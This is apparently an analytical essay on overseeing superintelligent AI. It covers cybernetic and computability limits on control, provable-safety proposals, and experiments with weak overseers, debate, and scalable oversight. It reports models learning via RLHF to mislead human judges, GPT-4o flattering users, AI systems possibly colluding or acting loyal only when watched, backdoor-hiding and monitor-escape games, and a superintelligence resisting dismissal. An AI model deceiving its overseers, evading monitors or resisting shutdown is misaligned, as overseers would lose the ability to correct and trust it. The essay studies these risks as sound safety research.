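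Knowing what outcome an agent will reach is valuable when that outcome covers everything the overseer cares about. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes being driven to the airport by a friend. He cannot predict each turn, but he gets into the car because he is confident they will arrive. He doesn't need to know the route because he trusts his friend not to do things like drive along the pavement to save a few minutes. An overseer who knows only that a superintelligent agent will succeed has no such assurance. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* points out that people who cannot predict the agent's actions will also be unable to predict the side effects of those actions.

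The charity might be nearly certain that its agent will find a compound that slows motor neurone disease in the trial, but still not know what the compound does to patients after the trial ends or what the agent does to the laboratories' other customers. The charity can also only predict that the agent will achieve its actual goal, which may differ from the one the staff think they gave it.

Arbital notes that Vingean uncertainty may disappear in a domain that is simple and closed enough. For example, nobody can surprise a competent player at noughts and crosses, because people already know the best moves. Few useful jobs are that simple, but narrowing a tool's task makes it easier for people to tell a good answer from a bad one.

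### Approving the work of a loyal system

Suppose the agent does have the charity's goal. *What Success Might Look Like* imagines such a future, in which a woman called Alice runs a superintelligence laboratory. A copy of the laboratory's AI looks after her and carries out her plans. It orders her breakfast and tells her how the research is going, but she cannot understand the details of what her company does.

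Alice and the charity's staff can each give or refuse permission, but an approval protects patients only if they would have refused a worse plan. Suppose the agent has proposed forty plans, all of which turned out well, and now proposes another that nobody can assess. The staff will approve it, and probably should. But they would also have approved a bad plan that came with an equally good explanation, so their approval does not protect patients in this case.

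Aguirre expects the advice to be good repeatedly, and asks at what point the human role shrinks to clicking "yes, go ahead". This can happen without anyone acting foolishly, because the charity would lose cures by refusing good advice and its staff don't have time to check it thoroughly. But the staff remain responsible. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it.

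A loyal system could help by slowing down, preferring plans that people can reverse, and bringing the staff the few choices that depend on their values, such as how much risk to accept for a patient with a year to live. This would leave the staff in a far better position than the slowed-down chief executive. But the system would be choosing which questions are about values and how to describe the options, and the staff couldn't check how well it chose. If it had misunderstood them on some point, they would have little chance of finding out. They also couldn't easily tell a loyal system from one that behaved loyally only while they were watching.

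### Rost's six tests

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks what would happen if people gave a superintelligence formal authority under the most careful conditions. In this scenario, the system at least tries to do its job, and a constitution restricts it to one field, such as checking whether countries keep a treaty. Human institutions can suspend or dissolve its role and must regularly renew its authority. Rost applies six tests from political theory and AI safety research, first to existing institutions and then to this system.

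| Test | What has to be true | Human example | Result for the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for its decisions | A secret risk score in criminal sentencing | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Accountability | Overseers can see what it does, demand reasons and impose penalties | Central banks | Failure that technical progress might fix |
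| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators | Failure that technical progress might fix, though this is disputed |
| Non-domination | People can contest its power over them | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It acts only where lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |
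| Resilience | The rest of government can carry on if it fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better institutions might fix |

Rost calls a failure structural if it persists however people build the system. On legitimacy, Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even with full access. In 2016, a Wisconsin court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS, with warnings about its limits. The score was hidden only because its developer claimed it as a trade secret, and the developer could have published it. Publishing a superintelligence's reasoning might not make it clearer. Rost concedes that if better tools could translate the reasoning into terms people understand, this would become an engineering problem.

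In the philosopher Philip Pettit's account of non-domination, someone dominates you if they have an unchecked capacity to interfere with you, even if they never use it. The usual remedy is to rewrite an institution's rules or replace its officials. Neither helps much when the capacity comes from a difference in ability.

The subsidiarity problem results from the system's success. Legislatures that see it do well in one field may vote to extend it to others. In a crisis it may act outside its field, and people may excuse this because the action worked. The borders between fields are also vague, and a very capable system can always find a connection that seems to justify crossing one. The remaining structural failure, a lack of resilience, comes from relying on a single system, so using several systems that check one another might fix it.

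Rost finds that the tests of legitimacy, accountability and non-domination depend on each other, because all three require overseers who can evaluate the system for themselves. A central bank may explain itself poorly, but it still has to answer legislators' questions and politicians can replace its governor, so each check makes up for weakness in another. If three independent checks each miss 20% of serious errors, only 0.8% get past all of them. But when overseers can't evaluate the system, the three checks miss the same errors, so together they catch hardly more than one would.

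One objection to Rost's argument is that a superintelligence was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory. Rost replies that human institutions get mixed results on the same tests. That is fair, but the argument is circular in a different way. Rost calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work, so the checks fail across a radical gap by definition. The analysis therefore explains why several safeguards could fail at once, but it cannot establish how large a gap would cause this or whether any real system will create one.

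### How people already oversee experts

The strongest reply to this argument is that people have always overseen experts who know more than they do. A patient cannot assess a surgeon's technique, a judge may be unable to follow the statistics behind a DNA match, and few company directors could do the chief executive's job. These arrangements are imperfect, but they work well enough that most people would rather rely on a surgeon than accept only operations they fully understand.

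Patients, courts and company directors can oversee people who know more than they do because they can rely on evidence and powers that do not require equal expertise. A patient can look up how many of a surgeon's patients survived, ask another surgeon, or refuse the operation. A court hears an expert from each side, and each has a reason to expose the other's weak points. Directors can see whether the company makes money and dismiss the chief executive if it doesn't. Oversight in these cases depends largely on track records, rival experts and revocable mandates, and a large gap in ability affects each of them differently.

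Track records are most useful for judging a more capable system when results are quick, frequent and easy for people to measure. The gap in ability hardly matters in these cases, because people can check whether a weather forecast was right without knowing how it was made. Rost thinks track records are the most promising basis for giving an AI legitimate authority, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz, who argued that people can have good reason to follow an authority whose reasoning they cannot reconstruct. But when a system reshapes an economy, it is hard to know what would have happened without it, and a superintelligence could learn to influence the figures people use to judge it.

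Track records are also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. If a surgeon performs 300 operations without a death, the true death rate could still be as high as 1% at the usual 95% confidence level. People would need to see about three million decisions without a catastrophe to show, with the same confidence, that a system causes one less than once in a million decisions. They would also have to assume that the system behaves the same way when the stakes are higher.

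Using rival experts as a check works only if the rivals are about as able as the system they criticise, so they would have to be other AI systems. Rost suggests that any workable scheme would need several that check one another. This could help a great deal, since it is often easier to confirm a flaw that a rival has pointed out than to find it alone. But AI systems trained on similar data may make the same mistakes, unlike surgeons who trained at different hospitals. The systems might also gain by cooperating with each other, and when they disagree, somebody still has to decide which of them is right.

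A revocable mandate requires the least understanding from overseers. Directors who don't understand a chief executive's strategy can still dismiss the executive because they have lost confidence, and a mandate that expires needs no decision. Rome limited its dictators to six months, and Cincinnatus, appointed in 458 BC, resigned after sixteen days. Rost observes that such limits held because the dictator lived among people who could punish him for ignoring them. A superintelligence would have to accept its dismissal or be unable to prevent it, and nobody has yet shown how to guarantee either. A system working at fifty times human speed could also do twenty-five years of human work in a six-month term.

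Directors also depend on what executives tell them. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (2026) suggests that even today's AI may disrupt this flow of information, because chief executives who can get analysis from a machine need their board's expertise less. A board that is told less is less able to use its right to dismiss executives effectively.

Human experts are also easier to oversee because their advantage is narrow. A surgeon knows more than the patient about surgery, but less than the hospital's lawyers about law and its accountants about money, and cannot outwit the medical regulator and the police as well. A superintelligence would be better than all of these people at their own jobs. The charity's ranking program is more like the surgeon. It may predict binding better than any chemist, but the staff can still test its predictions, compare it with another program and delete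 it.

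## What the impossibility theorems prove

Some writers use mathematics to argue that people could not control a superintelligence even in principle. Aguirre connects his fern example to a law from cybernetics, while others rely on proofs about what computers can decide. The core proofs are sound, so most of the disagreement is about whether their assumptions fit an AI system and the people who oversee it.

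### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The law of requisite variety comes from *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) by the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, who explained it as a game played on a table of outcomes. Each disturbance corresponds to a row. The regulator, meaning whoever or whatever is trying to keep things steady, sees the row and picks a column, and the cell where they meet gives the outcome. Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if the regulator always gave the same response, every disturbance would produce a different outcome.

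To get the same outcome from another row, the regulator must choose a column it has not yet used for that outcome. With c columns, it can produce the same outcome in at most c rows, so a table with r rows leaves at least r/c different outcomes.

Suppose the medical charity keeps its compound in a freezer that, left alone, would end each day 0 to 7 whole degrees too warm, with all eight values equally likely. The technician can do nothing or run a backup cooler that removes exactly one degree. If she runs it whenever the excess would be an odd number, the freezer ends the day 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees too warm. No rule can leave fewer than four outcomes, because two actions can at most halve the eight possibilities. If the cooler could remove any whole number of degrees from 0 to 7, she could hit the target every day.

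Ashby also stated the law in terms of entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. Eight equally likely disturbances have an entropy of 3 bits, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to identify one of them. Write D for the disturbance, R for the response and E for the outcome. The assumption about columns becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R), which means that for someone who knows the response, the outcome is at least as uncertain as the disturbance. The derivation takes one line:

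H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E)

Rearranging gives H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R). The term H(R|D) measures any randomness in how the regulator responds to a given disturbance. It is zero for a regulator that follows a fixed rule, which leaves H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R). For the technician, the lower bound is 3 − 1 = 2 bits, the entropy of four equally likely outcomes.

The law is a fact about tables, so no invention can overturn it, but it holds only when the assumption about columns does. If better insulation made the eight disturbances produce only four different temperatures, with two disturbances for each, the technician could reduce the outcomes to two with the same cooler. Ashby allowed for this by subtracting a further term, K, for whatever the surroundings absorb without the regulator's help. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* warns that people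 often quote a stronger version, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as whatever disturbs it. That version ignores K and is not true in general. For example, a bacterium looking for food has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement, yet it copes with a complicated environment.

### The good regulator theorem

In 1970 Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant published a related theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They counted regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible. They proved that the simplest regulator to achieve this gives one fixed response to each state of the system it regulates.

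Suppose a regulator sometimes gives one response and sometimes another in the same state, and the two lead to different outcomes. It could instead always give the response that leads to the more common outcome. This would make the outcomes less evenly spread and lower their entropy, so the original regulator was not optimal. If both responses lead to the same outcome, using both is needlessly complicated.

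The Good Regulator Theorem proves a good deal less than its paper's title implies. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* says that the title and summary may be the most misleading its author has seen on a mathematics paper. A regulator counts as a "model" if its responses are a function of the system's state, so a device that copies the state to its output would qualify. The proof also assumes that the regulator sees the state perfectly. Low entropy is an odd measure of success, since a freezer that is always exactly 6 degrees too warm has zero entropy even if it ruins every sample.

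The essay then proves a version in which the regulator does have to store a model. The regulator receives information in two batches, and the second determines which of many tasks it faces. To decide optimally while storing as little as possible, it must keep exactly the probabilities that the first batch implies for the state of the system. An overseer who reads reports in March without knowing what she will have to decide in June is in much the same position. However, she can settle for decisions that are good enough, and she needs to remember less if only a few kinds of decision can come up.

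### Outcomes that matter, and the off switch

A superintelligence could do far more things than people have responses for, but Ashby's law doesn't imply that it must escape their control. The law counts every difference between outcomes, including differences nobody cares about. Ashby defined successful regulation as keeping the outcome within an acceptable set. If the charity's compound survives at up to 6 degrees above the target, the technician's two responses are enough, and she only needs to run the cooler on the 7-degree days.

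Ashby thought that a regulator facing a very large system might also find that the disturbances vary less than they seem to, which would make an apparently impossible task possible. Restricting what a system can do has the same effect. He also argued that a regulator could build another with more capacity than its own. Ashby's law therefore doesn't rule out control by weak overseers with powerful helpers, although it doesn't guarantee that the helpers will do what the overseers want.

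Ashby's law also doesn't apply to an off switch, for a different reason. Pressing the switch stops the system whatever it was about to do, so every entry in the "off" column is the same, which violates Ashby's assumption that no column repeats an entry. One bit is therefore enough to stop the system, provided that the switch works and people can accept the system being stopped.

Knowing when to press it takes far more information. If ten of the agent's thousand weekly orders are bad, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of ten, and the staff would need about 78 bits to cancel exactly the right ones. Freezing the account takes one bit, but the staff still can't tell a dangerous week from an ordinary one without knowing what the orders contain and what could happen if the laboratories fill them.

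One of Ashby's exercises shows how easily an overseer can run short of information. A general faces ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre in ways that take a million bits a day to describe. His ten signallers each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the 10 million he would need for complete regulation. He could still do well if most of the manoeuvres made no difference to the battle, but he would need some way to learn which ones did.

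### Losing control without superintelligence

Chin and colleagues, using their broad definition of control, apply requisite variety to society as a whole. They distinguish a system's intrinsic variety (what it is capable of) from its effective variety (what it will actually do), and argue that only effective variety counts. A heating system powerful enough for a blizzard won't keep the house warm during one if someone has set it never to run at full power.

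AI can make people's variety insufficient by giving them more to deal with or by reducing their ability to respond. Chin and colleagues give the examples of courts and journals swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and fake submissions. Workers who rely on AI may also lose skills, and companies may cut staff in the mistaken belief that AI can replace them. In the freezer example, if the number of disturbances doubled to sixteen and the technician still had two responses, the minimum number of outcomes would double to eight. A court could similarly lose control of its caseload to programs that are cheap to run and produce a lot of material, even if none of them were superintelligent or sought power.

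The mechanism is plausible, but Chin and colleagues use "variety" to cover power, speed and reach as well as the number of possible responses. They are reasoning by analogy with Ashby's theorem, so it can't be used to calculate how many fake exhibits would be too many for a court. One remedy suggested by Ashby's K is for a journal to accept papers only from authors whose identity it has confirmed, which could keep out many of the fakes before an editor has to read them.

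### Why there is no perfect harm checker

A different argument for uncontrollability comes from computer science. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) consider a guard that examines a program before it runs and blocks it if it would harm people. They show that no such guard can be right about every program. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the task of working out whether a given program will eventually finish or run forever. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently proved that no general procedure can solve this problem for every program and input.

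1. Suppose someone has written a perfect checker called Harm. Given any program and any input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether running that program on that input would harm people.
2. Take any program T and input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anyone, but nobody may know whether it will ever finish.
3. Write a new program, HaltHarm, which runs T on I and, once T has finished, does something that harms people.
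4. HaltHarm harms people if T finishes, and never gets as far as the harmful step if T runs forever.
5. Give HaltHarm to the checker. If the checker reports harm, T finishes. If it reports no harm, T runs forever.
6. The same trick works for every T and I, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since nothing can, the perfect checker does not exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They conclude that no procedure can decide in every case whether to let it act. They also conclude from Rice's theorem, a more general result, that no procedure can even decide in every case whether a program is superintelligent.

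The proof does not depend on intelligence. An ordinary programming language can express HaltHarm, so there is no perfect harm checker for phone apps either. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that nobody can prove that opening an app won't set off a nuclear war, and that people sensibly use their phones anyway. They doubt that people could be as relaxed about a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what a superintelligence might be able to do, which the theorem does not cover.

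People can also settle particular cases without a general method. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with "busy beavers", the programs of a given size that write the most symbols before stopping. No procedure can identify them at every size, and in 2016 about forty programs of one small size were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled that size with a computer-checked proof.

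### Building only what people can check

The theorem rules out a checker that can correctly judge every possible program, but developers choose which programs to build. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept this result and point out that developers can make an unlimited number of provably safe systems by starting with parts proved safe and combining them in ways that preserve safety. They therefore propose building the guarantee into the design instead of checking for safety afterwards.

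Many neural networks make this easier because they do a fixed amount of calculation and always finish. Someone could in principle test such a network on every possible input, though even an input of 100 bits, about twelve letters, would require about 10³⁰ tests. Melo and colleagues suggest a method that takes less computation, in which a judging program checks each output and replaces any that fail the check with a harmless default.

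The guarantee can fail when the network runs in a loop, as it does in an agent. The loop may never finish, and the judge has only approved its outputs one at a time, so the judge would miss a forbidden trial that the charity's agent had split into harmless requests. Melo and colleagues propose making the agent stop after a set number of steps, in one of a small number of final states, perhaps 32, that experts have examined.

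Alfonseca and colleagues rejected this approach, arguing that verification works only for highly restricted programs and that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change could not work under such restrictions. They may be right, but this is a judgement about what people need from AI, and it doesn't follow from the halting problem. A drug-ranking program, for example, helps with disease without ever needing to run arbitrary code.

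People can also accept a checker that errs only by rejecting safe programs, because it rejects every program it cannot show to be safe. It would reject HaltHarm for containing a harmful step, without working out whether T finishes. Melo and colleagues describe a program that runs a copy of its own checker on itself and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted, so even a perfect checker would have to be wrong about it. A cautious checker rejects this program, which would then have behaved well, so people lose only a harmless program that somebody might have used.

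Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that no fixed verifier, however much computing power it has, can certify all the behaviour that complies with a policy once the behaviour is complex enough. Complexity means the length of the shortest program that could produce the behaviour. The result doesn't show how much useful behaviour a cautious verifier would have to reject, which matters more to anyone considering using one.

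### Yampolskiy's wider claim

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further than any of these theorems in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), arguing that people cannot fully control advanced AI and can hope at best for "safer AI", never AI that is completely safe. He borrows Yudkowsky's distinction between proving something impossible from stated assumptions and calling it impossible because one can't see how to do it, and says he is seeking a proof.

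Part of Yampolskiy's claim has been proved. Control is impossible if it requires a procedure that correctly judges every possible program. But he defines the control problem as how humanity can "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence", and no theorem covers a question that broad. The answer depends on what counts as safe and which systems people build.

Yampolskiy also concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a solution for that case would handle the easier ones. But the easier cases may be manageable even if the worst one is unsolvable. He agrees that people can fully verify and control a program that plays noughts and crosses, and he leaves the cases in between for later work. He expects technology to force people to face the worst case eventually, but that is a forecast about what they will choose to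 build.

His standard of safety is also much stricter than the one engineers use. He argues that partial safety is not enough when humanity's existence is at stake. But a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe is better than one in ten, so people who cannot eliminate the risk still have good reason to reduce it.

### Proofs of safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) think mathematics can provide the assurance that Yampolskiy considers unattainable. In *Provably safe systems*, they propose building powerful AI so that it provably meets requirements people have specified, and they argue that nothing else can guarantee control. People could require even an AI that nobody understands to supply a proof that each action it recommends is safe, and block any action that lacks one.

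This would help with the capability gap, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that a few hundred lines of code can check a formal proof. The overseers would need to trust those lines, but they wouldn't have to understand the AI or even read the proof.

They would still have to trust the world model and the safety specification that the proof relies on. In the scheme that Dalrymple and colleagues describe, the world model predicts the effects of the AI's actions, the safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that, according to the model, the AI meets the specification. The guarantee may be a complete proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm. For comparison, about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and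 better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% a decade.

The world model is a weak point because small errors add up. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps will really be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand and the plan has a thousand steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is only about 37%. To reach 90%, ε would have to be about one in ten thousand.

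Some of the facts a proof needs are also hard to obtain. Whether the charity's compound is toxic depends on details of human cells that nobody can deduce from the laws of physics. People are even harder to model, and Dalrymple and colleagues think that an accurate model of human behaviour would itself amount to artificial general intelligence. They suggest proving the plan safe for a range of things a person might do. That makes the proof more trustworthy, but a plan that is safe whatever anyone does may not accomplish much.

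The specification is also a problem, because "harm" is vague. The charity might define it as any abnormal result on a standard set of blood tests. That could work well until a powerful system searches for compounds that pass the tests and finds one that causes damage the tests don't detect. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

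Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. They say that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other approach to safety also rests on assumptions, which a formal model at least makes explicit. They also argue that accurate models of the world must be possible if an AI could plan well enough to threaten humanity. This last reply is the least convincing. A guarantee has to cover everything the AI might do, not just the one working plan a dangerous AI needs to find, and an AI's model is of little use to people who cannot check it.

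Recent work on the AI agents that companies already use has run into the same difficulties on a smaller scale. *Containment Verification* (2026) proves safety properties of the boundary through which an agent acts, whatever the agent's aims. But the proof applies to a mathematical description of the software that leaves out timing, hardware faults and several programs running at once. A badly written specification can also pass every check and still leave the running system effectively unmonitored.

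*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that when software translates ordinary-language rules into formal ones, the results are usually well formed but often change the rules' meaning. A proof based on a mistranslated rule gives false assurance. Monitoring agents as they run is the most mature method, but its guarantees reach only one or a few steps ahead. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, blocking most individually unsafe actions did not reliably get the whole task done safely.

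## Experiments with overseers weaker than the system

None of these proofs establishes how much more capable than its overseer a system can be before the overseer's judgement stops being useful. Researchers have tried to measure this since 2023. Nobody has a superintelligence to test, so they use substitutes, in which a small AI model judges a large one or a person judges answers about a text she hasn't read. Some overseers do very well and others do no better than chance. Much of the difference comes from whether they have anything reliable to check an answer against.

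### Checking an answer without producing it

The logic problem 3-SAT shows how much easier it can be to check a solution than to find one. The problem is a list of conditions on a set of on-off switches. Each condition names three switches and requires at least one of them to be in a stated position. With 100 switches there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible settings, and finding one that meets every condition may take a very long search. But if there are 400 conditions, you can check a proposed setting by looking at no more than 1,200 switch positions, without knowing how it was found or whether the person who proposed it is honest.

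If they claim that no setting works, you have no setting to check against the list. Some claims of this kind have short proofs, but nobody knows a way to give a short proof in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a way exists.

The medical charity's staff face both kinds of claim. A laboratory can test within days whether a compound binds to a protein, as the agent reports, but a report that the compound will harm nobody covers every patient and every year of treatment. Many of the claims that overseers want to check about a powerful system are of the second kind, such as that a program has no hidden flaw or that the accounts contain no improper payment.

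When people have no reliable way to check an answer, or checking takes too long, they judge it by signs that usually accompany correct answers, such as a confident tone and a well-organised argument. A system can learn to produce those signs even when its answer is wrong.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

In December 2023 Collin Burns, Pavel Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study of whether a strong model can learn from a teacher that makes many mistakes. They trained a small model, roughly as capable as GPT-2 from 2019, on correct answers and had it label new examples. They then trained the much stronger GPT-4 on those labels, errors included.

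They measured success by how much of the performance gap the student recovered:

recovered gap = (student's score − teacher's score) / (student's best possible score − teacher's score)

The student's best possible score is the one it gets when trained on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the student's best possible score is 90%, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap between the teacher's score and that best possible score.

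On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to encourage it to keep its own answer where it confidently disagreed with the teacher. With ordinary training, it recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot replies people would prefer.

GPT-4 had probably learned the relevant concepts already from the text in its first stage of training, so the labels only had to indicate which concept to use. That is encouraging for tasks that people understand, but it is weaker evidence about a theory of disease that no person has ever held, because no human text contains correct judgements about it. Burns and colleagues could also calculate the recovered gap only because they had the right answers. People supervising a superintelligence would often not have them, so they could not tell whether a student had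 surpassed its teacher or gone wrong in its own way.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a 2025 paper by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, reports that the student gains most when it and its teacher have learned different things, but that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. A charity that used one company's AI to check another's might therefore get less protection from each new generation of models, even as both AIs improved.

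### Debate

Another approach has two strong systems argue against each other while the overseer judges. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018, hoping that an overseer who couldn't find the flaw in an argument would recognise it once the opposing system pointed it out.

Julian Michael and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with human debaters who had read a story that the judges had not. The judges answered questions about the story correctly 84% of the time after a debate, against 74% after hearing from a single expert who argued for the wrong answer half of the time. In 2024 Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Human judges reached 88% accuracy after reading a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question. AI judges reached 76% and 48%. Making the debaters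 more persuasive made the judges more accurate.

Those judges lacked a text, which is different from lacking ability. A person who has not read a short story can still understand every argument about it, and Khan's debaters could quote passages that a program had confirmed were in the story. Later in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested weak AI judges on a wider range of tasks. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when everyone had the same information.

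A dishonest debater can also split a false claim into so many plausible parts that the honest one cannot find the bad part in a reasonable time. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a method in which one debater breaks the claim into parts and the other only estimates how likely each part is to be true. They proved that an honest debater can then win without needing far more computing power than the opponent, as long as the answer doesn't depend on very small differences in those estimates. This improves on the 2018 theory, but it isn't yet known how many practical questions meet the condition.

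### When approval is the target

Khan's persuasive debaters helped because each had an opponent. In September 2024, Jiaxin Wen, Ruiqi Zhong and colleagues published *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study of persuasion without an opponent. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people approve of. The researchers did not instruct the models to deceive anyone.

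The researchers had people judge a model's answers before and after this training, giving them three to ten minutes for each. Some answers were about long reading passages and others were computer programs. After training, people approved more answers, but the model was no better at the tasks. The training had made its mistakes harder to see, so the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for the reading questions and 18.3% for the programs.

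The judges would presumably have caught more errors with more time, so the figures depend on the time limit. But an overseer will always be short of time if her system works much faster than she does.

Something similar happened in April 2025 in a product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started to flatter people and endorse their doubts and angry impulses. The company explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Automated tests and user trials had gone well, and OpenAI released the update even though some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. Users were rating whether they liked a reply, which is easy to judge, but the harm came from the replies' later effects on them.

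### Oversight as a rated game

These experiments each measure one gap, or a few. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to find out how success changes as the gap grows. They treat oversight as a game between an overseer and a system that is trying to get past it, and they score both sides with Elo ratings, which chess players use. If the overseer has a rating of G in the game and its opponent has a rating of H, the overseer's chance of winning is

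p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the system has a 50% chance of success. An overseer rated 400 points lower has a chance of 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, and one rated 800 points lower has a chance of 1/(1 + 100), or about 1%.

Each model also has a general rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Engels and colleagues expected skill at a particular game to depend on general ability in three stages. Small improvements don't help a model that is too weak to play. Above some threshold, skill rises linearly with general ability until the model plays perfectly, after which more ability makes no difference. They confirmed the pattern with a game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and the first to say "21" wins. A player who says "16" can always win, even against a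 superintelligence.

AI models then played four games that resemble oversight more closely. When each side's performance is plotted against its general capability, the slope of the line shows how much that side gains from being more capable.

| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point general gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one player secretly working against them | Both sides improve, the villagers faster | 13.5% |
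| Debate | A judge must pick the right answer after hearing two debaters | Judges improve, debaters stay about level | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor must spot a flaw that another model hid in a program | Both sides improve, the attackers faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | Monitors improve, the escaping AI stays about level | 9.4% |

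At this gap, debate barely helps the judge, even though Debate has by far the highest percentage, because a judge who guessed would be right half of the time. Engels and colleagues also estimated the percentages from the fitted lines, assuming that the lines continue, and used whatever number of oversight steps gave the best result.

The steps form a chain like the one Aguirre compared to a fern charming a first-grader, except that each model checks the work of the next, somewhat stronger one. The chain succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the steps' chances multiplied together. Suppose two models of equal general ability are evenly matched in the game, and each point of general rating is worth one point in the game. A single step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each succeed 24% of the time, so both succeed less than 6% of the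 time, which is worse than the single step. But if the overseer's side of the game is easier by 400 points, the single step succeeds 50% of the time and both of the shorter steps succeed about 58% of the time.

So a chain of overseers is worth building for tasks where the overseer has the easier job. Engels and colleagues recommend looking for such tasks, ideally ones in which extra ability also helps the overseer more than its opponent. Their auditors started with an advantage in Backdoor Code, where even the strongest attackers did barely better than 50% against the weakest auditors. More capable attackers more often produced a flaw that worked, but their working flaws were no more likely to get past the auditor. This fits with Wen's findings, since nobody had trained these attackers on their auditors' approval. Training that rewards a model for convincing people may do more to make bad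 work convincing than general ability alone.

The games are much simpler than real oversight. The researchers told the models to misbehave, and a model that learned to misbehave in training might act differently. The hidden flaws were often obvious to people, and acting out an escape in a story is very different from escaping. The chain calculation also treats the steps as independent, although an overseer corrupted at the second step would do more harm than good at the third. These simplifications could make the estimates too high or too low. The figures are most useful for comparing tasks, and I would not read them as the odds of controlling a superintelligence, whose rating nobody knows.

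Even oversight that usually works is likely to fail eventually if people rely on it repeatedly. If it has a 1% chance of failing in each round and a single failure is permanent, the chance that people still have control falls below half after 69 rounds.

### A proof that people checked before they understood it

In October 2026 computer scientists had to judge a result that none of them could have produced or, at first, explained. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, was that for some fixed number c greater than zero, every method of solving 3-SAT with n variables needs at least about 2^(cn) steps in the hardest cases. Hundreds of papers assumed it to show that other problems were hard too.

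On 16 October an internal model at Anthropic found a faster method. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), the model produced 14 million tokens, or short pieces of text, without human input. A model at OpenAI found one on the same day. The number of steps is about 2 raised to a multiple of n log log n/√(log n). This exponent eventually becomes smaller than any fixed fraction of n, so the hypothesis is false.

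Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that OpenAI checked its proof the next day with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. People needed longer to check the proof. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) cites an account in *Science* that OpenAI's first version was "completely unreadable" and that a team spent ten days rewriting it. The site that hosts Anthropic's paper still lists the extent of human understanding as "some parts".

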